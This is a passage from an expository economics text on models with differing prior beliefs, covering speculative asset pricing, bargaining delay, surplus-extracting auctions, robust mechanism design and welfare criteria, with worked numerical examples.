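Both groups are risk-neutral and have plenty of money, and nobody can sell short (sell a borrowed asset in the hope of buying it back at a lower price). After the news, members of the group that values the asset more bid against each other until the price reaches their valuation. Before the news, an owner therefore expects to be able to sell for either $1 or 50 cents, so the asset is worth 75 cents to her, a third of which comes from the right to resell.

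Harrison and Kreps (1978), in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, define investors as speculating if they would pay less for a stock that they could never sell again. Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem does not apply here, because it requires traders to agree on how to interpret new information. The believers and sceptics agree on how likely the asset is to pay and how likely good news is, but not on what the news means.

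In Harrison and Kreps's example, a stock pays a dividend of $1 or nothing each period, forever, and a dollar next period is worth 75 cents now. Class 1 investors think the chance of a dividend is 1/2 after a period without one and 1/3 after a period with one. Class 2 investors think these chances are 1/3 and 3/4.

| Last period | Class 1's value if held forever | Class 2's value if held forever | Market price |
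|---|---|---|---|
| **No dividend** | $1.33 | $1.45 | $1.85 |
| **Dividend** | $1.22 | $1.91 | $2.08 |

Class 2 values the stock more in both cases, so we might expect its members to hold it all the time, at prices of $1.45 and $1.91. But a class 1 investor could then buy at $1.45, wait for the first dividend, and sell to class 2 at $1.91. She values this plan at $1.75, so the price after a period without a dividend must be at least that high. Class 2 investors will then pay more than $1.91 after a dividend, because they can later sell to class 1 for $1.75. The process stops when, in each state,

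price today = the highest value, among the classes, of 0.75 × (expected dividend + expected price next period)

The rule also allows prices that contain an ever-growing bubble, but these disappear if the stock has a known last dividend.

The exact result requires the ban on short selling. Without it, risk-neutral investors with unlimited money would want to make infinitely large bets against each other. Risk-averse investors would bet until they were all equally willing to bet more. Harrison and Kreps believe that speculation would survive in such a market but would be harder to see. It would disappear if investors could trade freely in claims on every possible event.

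Two of the model's assumptions about beliefs are harder to defend. The investors disagree about how likely each event is but agree on what the price will be if it happens, which Harrison and Kreps call a heroic assumption. Each class also remains certain of its own probabilities, whatever dividends it observes. Class 1's probabilities imply dividends in 3/7 of periods in the long run and class 2's imply 4/7, so a long enough record would contradict at least one of them. Wu and Guo (2003), in *Speculative trading with rational beliefs and endogenous uncertainty*, address this problem by allowing investors to differ only in ways compatible with plentiful past data. Because the economy in their model changes over time, investors can still disagree about what comes next.

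### Why optimists delay, and why they may not

Suppose two people have to divide a dollar. Tomorrow, chance will select one of them to make a final offer, and if the other refuses it, both get nothing. Whoever makes the offer can keep practically the whole dollar. Each thinks she has a 0.8 chance of being selected, and a dollar tomorrow is worth 90 cents today. Each therefore expects 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 cents from waiting, so to agree today they would need $1.44 between them, which is more than the dollar they have. With a common prior, the probabilities they assign to being selected would add up to 1. They would then need only 90 cents between them, so they would settle today.

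Economists had long used this argument to explain strikes and lawsuits. Yildiz (2003), in *Bargaining without a Common Prior*, showed that it depends on the deadline being close. Suppose the same two people can make offers in every period until the deadline, chance selects the proposer each time, and each always thinks her own chance is 0.8. Working backwards from the final offer gives the following totals:

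| Periods until the final offer | Total they would need to agree now | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | $1.44 | Wait |
| **2** | $1.30 | Wait |
| **3** | $1.17 | Wait |
| **4** | $1.05 | Wait |
| **5** | $0.94 | Agree |
| **6** | $0.93 | Agree |

With five periods to go, they know that if they do not agree now, they will wait until the end, when the dollar will be worth 59 cents in today's money. Each expects to get 80 percent of that, or about 47 cents, so they can agree. The proposer offers the other player 47 cents and keeps 53.

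With six periods to go, the two bargainers are each still just as optimistic about being the next to propose. But the next proposer will get only about 5 cents more than the other person, so this disagreement hardly affects what each expects to get. They agree at once, and the same reasoning applies at every earlier date.

In general, let δ be the discount factor (0.9 here), and let *y* be the amount by which the two people's probabilities of proposing add up to more than 1 (0.6 here). Let S be the total that they expect to receive from next period on. They agree now if δS is at most 1, and the total they expect at the start of the current period is then

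1 + y × (1 − δS)

Optimism is multiplied by 1 − δS, the amount they would lose by waiting one more period. If S is at least 1, this loss is at most 1 − δ, so the new total is between 1 and 2 − δ. Since 2 − δ is never more than 1/δ, they also agree one period earlier. Yildiz proved that two people agree immediately if they will remain optimistic for long enough and do not revise their beliefs about future proposers as they bargain. If there is no deadline and their optimism never ends, they never delay.

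Yildiz solves the game by repeatedly removing strategies that are never sensible at some stage, so the result does not require players to have learned each other's strategies. It does require their beliefs to be common knowledge, and it can fail if each player expects a large payoff from walking away, which either can do without the other's consent. In a later survey, *Bargaining with Optimism* (2010), Yildiz describes a result by Nageeb Ali that constant optimism can cause delay among three or more people, although the loss from delay vanishes as offers become more frequent.

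Learning offers a different explanation for delay. If Ada is optimistic about her bargaining position, she expects new evidence to support her view and Ben to settle for less once he sees it. Ben expects the same of her. Yildiz shows that both may wait until learning becomes too slow to justify further delay, by which time they may have lost about 17% of what they had to divide.

Watanabe applied this idea to medical malpractice cases in Florida from 1985 to 1999. According to Yildiz, Watanabe estimated that plaintiffs initially gave themselves a 96% chance of winning on average, while defendants gave the plaintiffs a 30% chance. Plaintiffs actually won about 50% of the time. The average time from filing to settlement was 7.4 quarters in the data and 6.6 in the fitted model.

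A simple model of a lawsuit indicates how large this disagreement is. If both sides are risk-neutral and will learn nothing before the trial, they fail to settle exactly when

plaintiff's probability of winning − defendant's probability that the plaintiff wins > total legal costs / award

With Watanabe's estimates, the left side is about 0.66, so the parties would go to court unless legal costs were at least about two-thirds of the award.

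### An auction that relies on exact beliefs

A seller who does not know how much bidders would pay usually has to leave them some of the gains from trade. Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, identify when she can earn as much on average as if she knew every bidder's valuation. They assume that the bidders have information about each other, and the seller profits by making them bet on it.

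Suppose Ada and Ben bid for a machine that each values at either $100 or $190. Each thinks there is a 2/3 chance that their valuations are the same, and a common prior fits these beliefs. The seller holds a second-price auction, where truthful bidding is always best. A bidder who values the machine at $100 never gains. A bidder who values it at $190 gains $90 if the other's valuation is $100, which has a 1/3 chance, so the expected gain is $30.

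To take this back, the seller admits only bidders who accept a side bet. A bidder pays the seller $60 if the rival bids high and receives $30 if the rival bids low. The expected cost of the bet is

- for a high bidder: 2/3 × $60 − 1/3 × $30 = $30
- for a low bidder: 1/3 × $60 − 2/3 × $30 = $0

The bet depends only on the rival's bid, so no bidder has a reason to change her own bid. The seller's average revenue rises from $130 to $160, the full average value of the machine to the winner.

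The scheme fails if bidders' beliefs differ even slightly from those it assumes. If a low bidder gives her rival a 0.4 chance of being high instead of 1/3, she expects to lose $6 on the bet and stays away. The scheme also requires bidders to honour bets they have lost. A low bidder with a high rival must pay $60 even though she does not get the machine. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) notes that full extraction is generally impossible if bidders must not lose money after the fact. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites an earlier proof that full extraction also fails when bidders are averse to risk or have limited liability.

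The scheme works only if bidders with different valuations also have different beliefs. A bidder might value the machine at $190 but, like the low bidders, give her rival only a 1/3 chance of being high. She would then expect to gain $60 from the auction and to break even on the bet. Any bet that took the $60 from her would also cost a low bidder $60, because they have the same beliefs. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, use this point to challenge the view that full extraction is the normal case. If the seller considers a set of priors that includes all mixtures of its members, and at least one prior in the set allows such a bidder, then full extraction is exceptional.

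### Rules that work whatever people believe

Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust Mechanism Design*, stop assuming that the designer knows the participants' beliefs. They ask when a rule that works in every type space, and so for every combination of payoffs and beliefs, must also work as an ex-post equilibrium, for which players need no prior. They prove that the two requirements are equivalent when the designer's goal specifies one outcome for each combination of payoffs. The equivalence can fail for other goals, including some that require payments to balance. If each person knows her own valuation, an ex-post equilibrium is one in which everyone has a dominant strategy, a choice that is best whatever the others do.

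In the example, the second-price auction passes this test, but the side bets do not. The seller gives up $30 of average revenue in return for a rule that does not depend on what Ada and Ben believe about each other.

*Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* (Zhang and Zhou, 2026) studies a designer who knows how valuations are distributed but not what people believe about one another, and who judges each rule by its worst case. It finds conditions under which she should ignore beliefs. Roughly, people with the same valuation but different beliefs must be tempted by the same lie, and the possible beliefs must be varied enough. If people with the same valuation are tempted by different lies because their beliefs differ, she can sometimes do better by asking about those beliefs and treating these people differently. In votes between two alternatives, under a further condition, the best rules are forms of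 majority voting.

*Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) reviews a related problem in which the designer does not know the distribution of valuations. If *n* buyers' valuations are drawn independently from the same unknown distribution, then under standard assumptions a second-price auction earns at least a fraction 1 − 1/*n* of the best possible revenue, or 90% with ten buyers. This result addresses the seller's uncertainty about the distribution and does not require the bidders to disagree.

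*Mechanism Design with Information Leakage* (2025) considers participants who are unsure of the order in which private information leaks among them. A rule that is proof against leaks under every common prior about this order remains so when the participants' priors differ. However, the upper limit on auction revenue that Myerson calculated in 1981 holds only under a common prior, and the seller can earn more when priors differ.

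Differing beliefs also matter when an employer writes a contract. Suppose effort costs a worker $30. The employer thinks effort raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points, so he expects a bonus of just over $60 for success to motivate her. If she thinks effort adds only 20 points, she won't make the effort for a bonus of less than $150. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies a series of decisions in which the two sides have different models of how actions lead to results. The employer has to infer the worker's model to design suitable contracts.

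### When a trade that everyone wants is wasteful

Economists usually count a change as an improvement if everybody affected prefers it. This standard is less convincing when people prefer the change only because they disagree about the facts. In Ada and Ben's bet on matching costs, Ben expected to gain 12.5 cents and Ada about 17. If an accountant charges each of them 10 cents to check the costs, both still want to bet, although together they are certain to end up 20 cents poorer.

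Two papers from 2014 propose different remedies. In *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong evaluate an arrangement by applying the same belief to everybody, repeating this for each person's actual belief and every weighted average of those beliefs. The arrangement is inefficient if, under each of these beliefs, some alternative is better for everyone. Ada and Ben's bet is inefficient because, whichever belief we use, one could pay the other a fixed amount equal to the bet's average result under that belief, and they would save the fees.

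Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, keep the requirement that everyone affected prefer the change under their own beliefs. They also require that everyone would prefer it under some single belief, which nobody need hold. The bet fails the added requirement because it reduces the owners' total wealth, so no single belief can make both expect to gain. Cancelling the bet is not an improvement either, since both owners want it. The no-betting criterion therefore doesn't support the bet, but unlike the first criterion, it doesn't count against it.

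The two criteria can also give opposite answers. Suppose a firm can create another of the $1 assets at a cost of 60 cents, and its owner shares the sceptics' beliefs. The firm sells the asset to a sceptic for slightly less than 75 cents, and after good news the sceptic sells it to a believer for slightly less than $1. All three expect to gain. Yet the believers and the sceptics both think the asset has a 1/2 chance of paying, so its expected payoff is 50 cents under every weighted average of their beliefs. By Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong's criterion, creating it for 60 cents is therefore wasteful.

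Someone who agreed with the believers about good news and with the sceptics about bad news would think the asset has a 3/4 chance of paying. Under her belief, the firm and both investors gain, so the project passes Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler's criterion, although nobody involved holds this belief. The first verdict seems more persuasive here, but it depends on the assumption that the truth lies between the beliefs people actually hold.

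In the bargaining example, waiting four periods for the final offer shrinks the dollar to 66 cents whoever is right, so the delay is inefficient by Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong's criterion. But each person expects about 52 cents from waiting, so neither would prefer an even split today. Yildiz shows that such delays can be inefficient even by the parties' own beliefs, because both would rather let tomorrow's proposer take everything, which each values at 72 cents. Replacing a slow gamble with a faster one is therefore an improvement by the usual standard.

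Some litigants write contracts that combine a bet with insurance. In the "high-low" agreements that Yildiz describes, the two sides go to trial after agreeing that the defendant will pay a large amount if he loses and a small amount if he wins. These agreements can suit litigants who are optimistic and averse to risk, although they still have to pay for the trial.

### How much these models rule out

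These models rule out some outcomes, which answers the strongest version of the charge that differing priors can explain anything. In Harrison and Kreps's model, the stock's price cannot be lower than what the most optimistic class of investors would pay to hold it forever, whatever the investors' priors are. Even extreme optimism cannot explain delay between two people who meet the conditions of Yildiz's theorem. Evidence can also count against an explanation based on differing priors. Yildiz cites Henry Farber and Max Bazerman's study of arbitration in which the arbitrator must choose one side's final offer. Parties settle more often under this system than when the arbitrator can choose any outcome, and Farber and Bazerman argue that optimism alone cannot explain the difference.

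A weaker version of the charge still holds, because an economist who chooses the priors after seeing the result can often fit it. Suppose the believers think the asset will pay with probability 1/2 + *x* after good news and 1/2 − *x* after bad news. The price before the news is then 1/2 + *x*/2, so some value of *x* fits any price from 50 to 75 cents. But the price after the news tests the model. If the price before the news is 60 cents, *x* is 0.2, so the price must rise to 70 cents after good news and fall to 50 after bad news. The economist could also test the model by asking investors what they would pay if they could never resell, since the model implies that they would all answer 50 cents.

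Independent evidence about beliefs is therefore important. Morris argues that motives other than differing beliefs can't explain how much people trade on financial markets, and suggests looking to psychology for the source of those beliefs. One possible source is overconfidence, the tendency to overestimate how precise one's own information is. Yildiz cites surveys that find self-serving bias even among experienced negotiators. Watanabe's estimates of litigants' initial beliefs are weaker as independent evidence, because he inferred them by fitting his model to the cases rather than by asking the litigants.
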